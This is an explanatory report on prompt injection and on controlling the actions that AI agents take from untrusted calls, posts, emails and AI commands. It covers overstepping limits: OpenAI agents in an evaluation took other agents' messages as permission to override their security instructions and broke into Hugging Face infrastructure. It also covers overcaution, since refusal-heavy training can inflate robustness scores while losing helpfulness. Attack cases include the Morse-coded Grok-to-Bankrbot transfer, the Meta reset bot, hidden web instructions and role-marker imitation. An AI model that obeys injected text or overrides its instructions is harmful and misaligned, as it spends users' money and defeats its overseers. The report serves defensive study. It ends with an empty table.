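# Controlling what AI commands, phone requests and public posts can trigger in automated systems

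## How an outside message becomes an action

An acting system is software that takes actions, such as making payments or changing accounts, in response to incoming messages. Examples include a bank's telephone menu and a trading program that reacts to the news. For decades, programmers wrote rules by hand for which action each message should trigger. In many newer systems, the action is chosen by a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such systems are called agents.

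Agents are appealing mostly because they can handle requests that nobody planned for. They also take in a lot of untrusted input, meaning content that someone without authority over the system could have written or altered, such as a caller's words, a public post, an email or an order from another AI. The danger is that this input can trigger a consequential action, one that costs money, exposes data, changes access or is hard to undo.

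### From arrival to execution

Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. It receives an email with an invoice attached and a request to use a new bank account. The email can lead to a payment through five stages: arrival, conversion, interpretation, choice of action and execution.

The email arrives on a channel open to anyone who knows the address. Some outsiders never contact the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced attacks through content a model retrieves, separated active delivery, for instance by email, from passive delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text on a web page or in a social media post and waits for a search to pick it up. A check at arrival can only concern the sender and the route, such as whether the address is known, the signature is valid, or the caller's phone company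 vouches for the number.

Next, software converts the message into something it can process. Speech recognition turns a call into a transcript, a parser extracts the text from a PDF, or a form reduces the message to an amount and a date. The outsider still wrote all of this content, including any parts a human reader wouldn't notice. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar even when the person viewing the page could not see them. A designer can use this stage to discard most of the message, for example by passing on only an invoice number and a sum, so that persuasive text never reaches the later steps.

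An agent differs from older software in how it interprets a message. The converted message joins a longer text, the context, which also contains the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the results of earlier steps and notes saved from past sessions. Anyone who wrote part of the context has in effect written to the agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that finds a recipe and orders the ingredients. It reads unauthenticated recipe blogs alongside authenticated input from its user and its pantry database. Saved notes deserve particular suspicion because a sentence that an attacker plants in memory today can affect a different task later. At this stage, a filter could look for embedded commands, or the system could record where each passage came from.

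An older program applies a fixed rule to choose an action. A model instead writes a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, which names an operation (transfer funds) and its parameters (how much, to which account). *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an execution layer carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model then proposes the next call. Nobody fixes the sequence beforehand. Outsiders cannot write a tool call, but their data can end up inside one. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that what one call reads can flow into the parameters of the next, and that this can do harm even when every call fits what the user wanted. For example, an employee may ask the agent to pay a supplier, and the agent may take the account number from an outsider's email. A check at this stage would compare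 the proposed call and its parameters with the user's request.

When the call is executed, the bank receives it under the company's own credentials, as a valid order from a genuine customer. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each call should be authorized at this point, rather than under a broad permission that the company grants once at the start. A spending limit, a list of approved payees or a request for a person's consent could also be applied here. None of these depends on the model having read the email correctly. The number of places that need such a check is growing quickly. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 tools for agents in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a rising share of them can take actions rather than only read data.

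### Data and instructions

Databases once had a similar problem with text from strangers, and programmers found a solution. If a program builds a database query by joining a visitor's text to its own command, the visitor can change what the command does by typing a fragment of the query language SQL. This attack is called SQL injection. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference among web developers, recommends parameterised queries instead. The programmer first writes the whole command with a question mark where the visitor's text will go, such as "find the balance of the user whose name is ?". The program then sends the name separately. Whatever the visitor typed, the database looks for a user with exactly that name, and so it "will always distinguish between code and data".

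OWASP also warns that an attacker can submit an ordinary value, such as a record number, that the program has the right to use but the attacker does not. Separating data from commands does not prevent this.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that holds the place of data in a database query. It receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a likely continuation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may comply.

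Developers do mark the parts of the sequence, with tags showing which text came from the operator, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards such marks as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. Part of the reason is how models represent words. A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given word gets the same list whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state the consequence as a formula. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess about which one a given representation came from is wrong with probability

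½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two kinds of text produce entirely separate representations and 0 when they produce identical ones. For single words the overlap is certain, so the error cannot be zero. For the model's later internal states, which take in the surrounding text and the tags, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

Measurements make the assumption plausible. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. They used identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The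 average was 83% without tags and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as a user's message. The probe's output therefore depended almost entirely on how the text sounded, even when the tags were wrong or missing.

A model can be built to distinguish instructions from data more firmly. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the same word has a different embedding as data than as an instruction. Averaged over the models tested, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the attacker's result) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models were fairly small and had no special safety training.

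Prompt injection is text or speech that a model was meant to treat as data but obeys as an instruction. In the direct form, attackers give the instruction to the model themselves. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, mentions a case in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) in which somebody got a car dealership's chatbot to sell them a car for $1. In the indirect form, the instruction is inside content that the model reads while working for someone else, as with the CV. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that treat any instruction inside an email as an attack, because the user may have written the email and may want the agent to follow it. On their account, an indirect injection has occurred when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

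Schneier compares this with the telephone network of the 1960s. The switches that connected calls took commands as tones on the same line that carried voices, so a caller could call for free by whistling at 2,600 Hz into a pay phone. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to have the right pitch. AT&T changed some tones and tried to keep others secret, but people kept finding new tricks. A redesign in the 1980s, Signaling System 7 (SS7), ended the whistling by moving the commands to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that anyone can make the same separation in today's language models, since their usefulness comes from letting data change what they do, but he expects some researcher will eventually find a way.

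SS7 stopped callers from issuing commands to the phone network by carrying commands on a separate channel. But according to Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection*, an investigation of surveillance through mobile networks, SS7 cannot verify where a command came from or whether someone altered it on the way. Its designers assumed that only a small group of phone companies that trusted one another would use it. Surveillance firms now lease or otherwise obtain access to the channel and locate people's phones by sending commands that appear to come from legitimate operators. A separate channel for commands is therefore useful, but it still needs controls on who can send them.

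### The confused deputy

Even a system that never mistakes data for a command can misuse its permissions on an outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing information was lost.

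Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when it was written. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

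Like the compiler, the invoice agent has a power that the people sending it input lack: it can pay from the company's account, and the suppliers whose text it reads cannot. David C thinks the agent's position is worse than the compiler's, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" and designers can only reduce the risk. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, since no supplier may draw on the company's account.

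### Four questions about one message

The operating system at Tymshare correctly determined that the compiler had permission, but the file was still lost. People easily make this kind of mistake because they confuse four questions about a message: who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether the sender may order this action, and whether what it says is true.

Caller ID authentication can show whether a number was altered, but it only partly establishes who is calling. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating calls, the phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and rates how much it knows about the caller. An A means that the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, a B means that it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a C means that it only passed on a call from elsewhere. The receiving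 company can then confirm that nobody changed the number in transit. The *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) from the FCC, the US telephone regulator, says that call authentication "often does not let them know who is calling". Many calls also arrive with no signature because the system works only on internet-based networks.

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may order the action. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication does not imply authorisation, since an agent can present a valid credential and still lack authority for the particular request. Neither check shows that the message is true. A supplier with every right to request payment can send a genuine, unaltered invoice by the agreed route for goods that never arrived.

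Channels differ in how much help they give with these questions, and in how long a system has to ask them.

| Channel | Who can write | Proof of origin that comes with the message | How fast the system must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Anyone who can dial the number | At best a signed statement about the caller's number; often nothing | Within seconds, while the caller waits |
| Public post | Anyone with an account | The account name, which says little about who is using it | No fixed limit, though trading programs compete on speed |
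| Email | Anyone who has the address | Often a signature from the sending domain, not from the person | Minutes to days |
| AI command | Whoever directs the sending AI, and possibly anyone whose text it has read | Often a credential for the sending program, not for the person behind the request | Often seconds or less, though the sender can usually wait |

An AI command is an instruction that an AI system produced and no person gave directly. The sending AI may have obeyed a stranger, so the command can be unsafe even when both machines have credentials. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents that hand work to one another, therefore treats an agent as hostile by default once it has read a message, a saved memory or a tool's output. The rows in the table also overlap. In the Grok and Bankrbot transfer, one AI treated the other's public reply as a payment order.

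Security checks slow an agent down. Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant, they would give up intelligence by using a narrow system that takes food orders and passes everything else to a manager. A company paying invoices could more easily give up speed.

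### Five places for the control

Engineers and researchers disagree about where on the path from message to action the main control should be. Some would put it in the model, using training and filters to make it recognise and ignore injected commands. Others would let a message through only as a few fields that ordinary software can check. Supporters of origin labels argue that a system can block untrusted data from reaching a dangerous action if it marks data as trusted or untrusted and keeps the mark on every copy. Another group wants senders to prove both who they are and what they may order. Others expect some bad messages to get through regardless, so they would limit what the system can do on its own and have a person approve anything beyond that.

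## Cases where unchecked messages triggered payments, account resets and trades

In 2026 two companies, Bankr and Meta, had to explain how outsiders had got their AI-assisted software to do something harmful, and others dispute parts of both explanations. Two older cases are useful comparisons: a false news post that moved the American stock market in 2013, and a series of phone calls to a human help desk in 2023. In all four cases, the person or software that took the final step had permission to take it.

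### A payment order in a public reply

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on X that tag its bot, Bankrbot. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot took 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet tied to Grok's account and sent them to a stranger.

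The stranger had tagged Grok in a post that contained Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded the message and published the result, a request in plain English for Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot read the reply and sent them. The original post has since disappeared, so this reconstruction relies on other users' descriptions of it and on Bankr's explanation.

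Bankrbot carried out the command because Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. This rule is reasonable for a person's account, since only someone who can log in can post from it. But Grok's account routinely replies to strangers, and a stranger who can steer the wording of a reply has some control over the account without logging in.

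The attacker had also prepared the wallet by sending it a Bankr Club Membership token, a digital membership card that switched on the wallet's full transfer abilities, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. An outsider could therefore widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a token.

An earlier version of Bankr had a check that would have stopped the payment. Its developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that version ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass injected orders to another. The programmers left this rule out when they rewrote the bot. CryptoSlate argues that a list of approved recipients, a spending limit or a person's confirmation would also have changed the outcome. Bankr's documentation already described some such controls, including recipient lists and a read-only mode.

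Estimates of the loss vary with the price of the token. CryptoSlate put the transfer at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gave about $150,000 as its headline figure and $174,000 as the value at the time, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists about $200,000. The sources agree on the number of tokens, but the recipient sold them quickly, which may have pushed the price down. The evidence therefore supports only a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

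0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds came back, which would leave an estimated $30,000 to $40,000 missing. CryptoSlate mentioned reports that the attacker would keep some of the tokens as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community found out his personal details.

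Bankr has since put back a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on X replies. The block closes this route, but another chatbot that replies to strangers in public could open a similar one. An owner has to turn on the optional controls, and 0xDeployer said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

Bankr calls the incident a prompt injection, but the term only loosely describes Grok's part. Chatbots routinely decode messages for users, and the text Grok published was harmless until Bankrbot treated it as a payment order. Training Grok to be more cautious might have helped, but Bankrbot was the system that could make payments, and it had no way to check whether anyone entitled to spend the money had authorized a post from Grok's account.

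### Password resets for other people's Instagram accounts

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began launching an AI support assistant worldwide. Meta (2026) advertised that the assistant could act for users as well as advise them, for instance by resetting a password, and that it typically responded in under five seconds. The company had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. These users are hard to serve safely because they cannot prove they own an account by logging in. A recovery system has to check something else, usually an email address or phone number already on file.

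Attackers asked the assistant for help with other people's accounts and gave it their own email addresses. The system sent them password reset links without checking that the addresses matched those on file. The attackers could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

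Meta and the press explain the failure differently. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to compare the two addresses. Journalists mostly wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, described a video in which someone asks the bot to link an account to a new address. Krebs on Security (2026) reported from a similar video that the bot then sent a one-time code to that address. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the bot, and also quoted Meta's explanation.

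The two explanations are largely compatible. The attackers lied to the bot about who they were, but the videos show no hidden text or clever argument. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, thought the case hardly counted as an example of it. He thought the mistake was letting a support bot hand over an account in one step. Checking the requests against the stored address would have blocked them all, however the bot had read them.

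Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug because it is still expanding its AI products. The distinction it draws between the tool and the code path also means little to users, since the company removed the faulty path by switching the tool off. But the hackers' statements support Meta's account. According to Krebs on Security, they said the method failed on accounts with a second login step, which worked the same way regardless of the bot's response.

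In its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dated the breach 17 April and its discovery 31 May. It counted 20,225 people as affected and dated its notice to them 19 June. The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gave a larger figure, but the two numbers probably count different things. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which summarised the Times report, described about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers compromised roughly 20,000. In Nebraska, Meta counted only people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It called that number an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets.

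The hackers could read private messages, birth dates and contact details, though Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. Some wanted the account names themselves, because short names sell for high prices, and claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others posted pro-Iranian images from the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

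Meta said it turned off the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem. It then made every affected account pass a security check before anyone could log in. The Next Web reported that more users lost access two days later, and that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. This is weak evidence that it did, because people selling stolen accounts have reason to make that claim, and Meta's own security check may have locked some users out.

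Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to repair the address check and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. In internal documents obtained by The New York Times, staff recorded a decision to pause only one experiment, a password chat on Instagram, and "leave all products on".

### A false news post and a falling market

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama appeared on the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army said it had taken over the account, and the AP said hackers had been trying to steal its journalists' passwords.

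Unlike the posts that moved Grok's tokens, this one gave readers false information rather than an instruction, and traders and trading programs responded on their own. There was good reason to trust the source, since the account did belong to the AP, which has a strong record. But nobody else had confirmed the claim, and no other major news organisation was reporting an explosion at the time.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 145 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes. Reuters calculated that the companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion in market value. The AP and the White House denied the story, prices recovered within minutes, and the Dow finished the day higher than it started.

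The $136.5 billion figure measures how far prices moved, not how much investors lost. People who sold during the dip lost money to those who bought from them, but the amount is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the selling was automatic. Because prices fell so fast, many commentators blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words and trade on them. Such programs existed, but people could see the post too, and the financial data company Bloomberg had started showing Twitter posts on traders' screens that month. Other programs don't read the news but sell or withdraw their offers to buy when prices drop, which can deepen a fall that a person started. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford concluded in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2016) that the speed of the episode and the secrecy of the trading programs make causal claims difficult.

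Requiring a program to find a second source before it trades would restrain a program that reads posts, but not one that reads only prices. The second program reacts to the fall in the market that the false message caused, and that fall is real.

Twitter suspended the AP's account until the agency regained control of it, and a month later introduced an optional login code sent by text message. The code made accounts harder to steal but did not change how trading systems responded to posts. Trading firms rarely publish their rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether many of them changed anything.

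### Phone calls to a help desk

The best evidence about harmful phone requests concerns calls answered by people, and much less is public about automated lines. The August 2023 attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is an unusually detailed case. Clorox described it in a July 2025 lawsuit against Cognizant, which ran its help desk. The details are Clorox's allegations, but it quoted transcripts of the calls.

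According to Clorox, a caller posing as an employee told a Cognizant help desk agent that they had no password and could not connect, and the agent gave them a new one without checking who they were. The caller also got agents to reset the employee's second login step, and later did the same for another employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers and that the agents skipped it.

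The attacker used these logins to enter Clorox's network. The company took systems offline and processed orders by hand, and its products ran short in shops. Clorox estimates the damage at about $380 million, including roughly $49 million to repair its systems. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk tasks, not to manage its cybersecurity.

The Instagram attackers made nearly the same request in a chat window. If Clorox's transcripts are accurate, human agents don't always verify a requester's identity, although The Next Web wrote that one would have done so before changing an account's email address. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that bots and human support staff are both eager to help and open to persuasion. Automation mainly changes the scale of the problem. Whoever called Clorox's help desk had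 to get an agent to perform each reset, while Meta's tool could repeat the same mistake for thousands of accounts.

The clearest public evidence for an automated phone line comes from a test. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, made a synthetic copy of his own voice and played it to the phone service of Lloyds Bank, which used customers' voices to identify them. After he also gave his date of birth, the line accepted the recording and let him hear the balance and recent transactions of his own account. Cox had permission to access this information and moved no money, so the test shows that one line's identity check could fail, but not how often thieves have exploited that weakness.

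Help desk calls may also have led to more recent breaches. The private-equity firm Apollo Global Management disclosed that attackers used social engineering (manipulating people) to get into some of its cloud systems in July 2026. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, noted that such attacks commonly begin with a help desk call, but did not establish that this one did.

### How often hidden instructions appear on web pages

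Incident reports mostly cover successful attacks that somebody noticed. Researchers can better estimate the number of attempts by searching web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, whether or not any agent has obeyed them.

Threat researchers at Google looked for prompt injection in 2026 using Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. They first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most matches were harmless articles about the subject, so the researchers had the company's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and then reviewed the results by hand.

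Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI to change its tone. Some site owners wanted to influence how an AI summarised their page, to promote their business over others or to keep AI agents away. A few passages were meant to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered the destructive commands unlikely to succeed and thought most of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

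The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute count, so we can't use this increase to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. The search also missed unfamiliar wording and most social media, including X, where the Grok attack took place.

Even a full count of pages with hidden instructions would not show how often agents encounter them, because agents do not pick pages at random. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes two campaigns that filled pages with keywords to raise them in search results. One campaign's pages posed as documentation for programmers and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a fake $3 licence. The other campaign imitated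 DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI agents to recommend the imitation as the real site.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it on these pages with each of 26 language models, using no real money. Four of the models paid for the fake licence. No model accepted the DeBank imitation when given the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the imitation when it was presented among other web pages, and a different model accepted it when it was presented alone.

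Four out of 26 is about 15%, but this is not an estimate of the share of agents in use that would pay, because Zscaler gave every model equal weight, however many people use it, and deliberately set no spending limit. No agent in real use has been confirmed as a victim. SC Media reported that the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum the page asked for. Amit Banker, a director at Zscaler, suspects that the scammers kept the price low to stay within agents' usual spending limits. If he is right, some attackers are already designing scams to get past one of the controls that CryptoSlate recommended after the Grok transfer.

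Incident reports cannot supply the missing rate either. Calculating it would require knowing how many requests a system handled and how many attacks it blocked, and neither Bankr nor Meta has published those numbers. The known cases became public because Bankrbot's payment is on a public ledger, American states require companies to report breaches like Meta's, and Clorox went to court. A company that quietly reverses a bad payment may leave no public trace. The AI Incident Database relies largely on outside reporting, and its entry on Grok is based on two articles. Sometimes the operator doesn't know about the attacks either. By Meta's dates, the Instagram breach began 44 days before it was discovered.

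## The case for training models and filters to recognise injected commands

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that reading more varied sources exposes an agent to more malicious data but also improves its decisions. Model developers, especially OpenAI, want to keep that benefit, so they conclude that the model itself must identify whose instructions to follow.

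To be useful as an assistant, a model must follow some instructions that did not come from its developer, although ignoring them all would stop prompt injection, as Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish but refuse when the same user orders it to sell a car for $1. Both requests come from the same person through the same channel, so the chatbot has to understand them to treat them differently.

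### Ranking the sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking instructions by source. The system message, in which a developer sets up the application, ranks first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally the results of tool calls, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore one that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them, and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

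To teach this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers used examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For the conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. A second model wrote injections into search results and earned a reward whenever it misled the first. The first model then learned to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

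The researchers also tried describing the ranking in the system message, with no special training. This worked much less well.

OpenAI has since added more levels of authority and lowered the level given to outside text. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it, for example by telling an agent to follow the steps in a particular file. The October 2026 revision updated these rules and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. This could help an invoice agent notice that nobody at the company asked to change a supplier's bank details, unless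 an outsider wrote the context it relies on.

### Training on conflicts

OpenAI published a more demanding version of the training in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the desired behaviour with sets of responses. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then

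Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they have none.

Suppose a developer allows only the answers "Yes" and "No". A user who asks whether Rome is in Italy narrows the choice to "Yes". But if a user demands a full paragraph, neither answer meets the demand, so the model ignores it and follows the developer's rule.

The formula removes an instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-priority one. The instruction "Please use our new account" in a supplier's email does not conflict with an employee's request to pay that supplier, so the formula keeps it. The Model Spec addresses this by giving the email no authority to instruct the agent, but the agent may still accept the account number as a fact.

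Guo and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a score for each answer adjusts its later behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is hard, which teaches it nothing about which instructions take priority. If another model scores the answers, some scores will be wrong. The model being trained can also earn a high score by refusing everything.

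The researchers therefore chose very easy tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a PIN or answering only in valid JSON, a standard data format. Each task came with a high-ranked instruction and a blank space for a lower-ranked message, which a separate attacker model filled. After each attempt, the attacker received the response of the model being trained and whether it passed, then revised its message within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answered the final version several times and earned a reward for each answer that followed the high-ranked instruction. As it improved, the attacker had to find harder messages. Training a model on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses is called adversarial training.

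Some tasks only looked dangerous. In one, the system message gave a password and said it was not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's average robustness score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but its helpfulness on a safety test fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can easily become more resistant to attack by refusing more requests, so a developer who reports only robustness can hide the loss of helpfulness.

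Training on the full set of tasks raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, though paid attackers who could refine their attempts still sometimes succeeded. The training also lowered the model's share of wins from 71% to 66% when graders compared its chat answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, automated attackers search for injections that unfold over many steps. When they find a new class of injection that works, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve its monitoring.

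*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats a violation near the top as more serious than one near the bottom. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, looked for a gap in the training examples. They started from an incident during an evaluation, in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions.

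In most existing training sets, a restriction conflicts with a task or with another restriction. Chen and colleagues added 9,544 examples in which two complete tasks compete, each ordering the model to process the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the upper and lower case letters of the system message. The correct response puts the user's order inside the tags without carrying it out. The examples are artificial, but the training also helped in a more realistic situation. Before the training, a small model asked to analyse a software project tried to run an installer, following an instruction in the project's README file. Afterwards it summarised the project and asked before running anything. Its performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the new training.

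### Marking outside text

The ranking is useful only if the model can tell where each passage came from. Wallace and colleagues noticed that developers often put an instruction to summarise a stranger's text in the same message as the text itself. They advised putting the instruction in the system message and the text in a separate one. Within a message, developers can mark outside text with delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags. The first Model Spec, quoted at length in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume by default that quoted passages, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them as information.

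Delimiters influence a model mostly because of its training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that even ordinary training data teaches models to respect roles, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always obeys the system message. This makes a wrong label dangerous. If a program is carelessly written and files a stranger's email under a privileged role, the model will give the email more weight, as it was trained to do. Attackers have also written text that imitates the markers of a privileged role. The application assigns the real role, so the imitation changes only how the text looks, but experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a passage's appearance strongly affects how a model processes it.

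### Filters around the model

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories such as harmless and malicious. An input classifier checks a message before the agent processes it, and an output classifier checks the agent's answer or proposed action. For the invoice agent, the input classifier would examine the supplier's email and the output classifier would examine the payment order.

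*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a set of classifiers from the Chinese company Ant Group, checks both an agent's inputs and its outputs. The input check comes first because it can stop an attack before the agent has done anything. The output check is meant to catch attacks that arrive later through tool results or messages from other agents. A decision takes about 50 milliseconds, too short for a caller to notice. To stay fast and simple, the classifiers judge each message or response separately, so they are not designed to detect an attack spread over several harmless-looking messages.

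Guo and colleagues tested a slower output check, in which a second copy of the model read the whole conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answer respected the ranking. The check helped their newly trained model little against a fixed set of attacks, but it slowed down attackers who kept adapting.

All four SingGuard models had F1 scores of at least 94% on Ant Group's own tests. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacks that the classifier catches). The main test had 29,474 malicious messages and 33,957 harmless ones, but attacks make up a much smaller share of messages in almost all real channels.

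### A hundred attacks in a million messages

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it will catch 99 attacks, miss one, and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. About one alarm in a hundred will be a real attack.

The same filter would look very good in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. The attack numbers here are invented, but the effect appears whenever attacks are rare.

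| What the filter screens | Malicious messages | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
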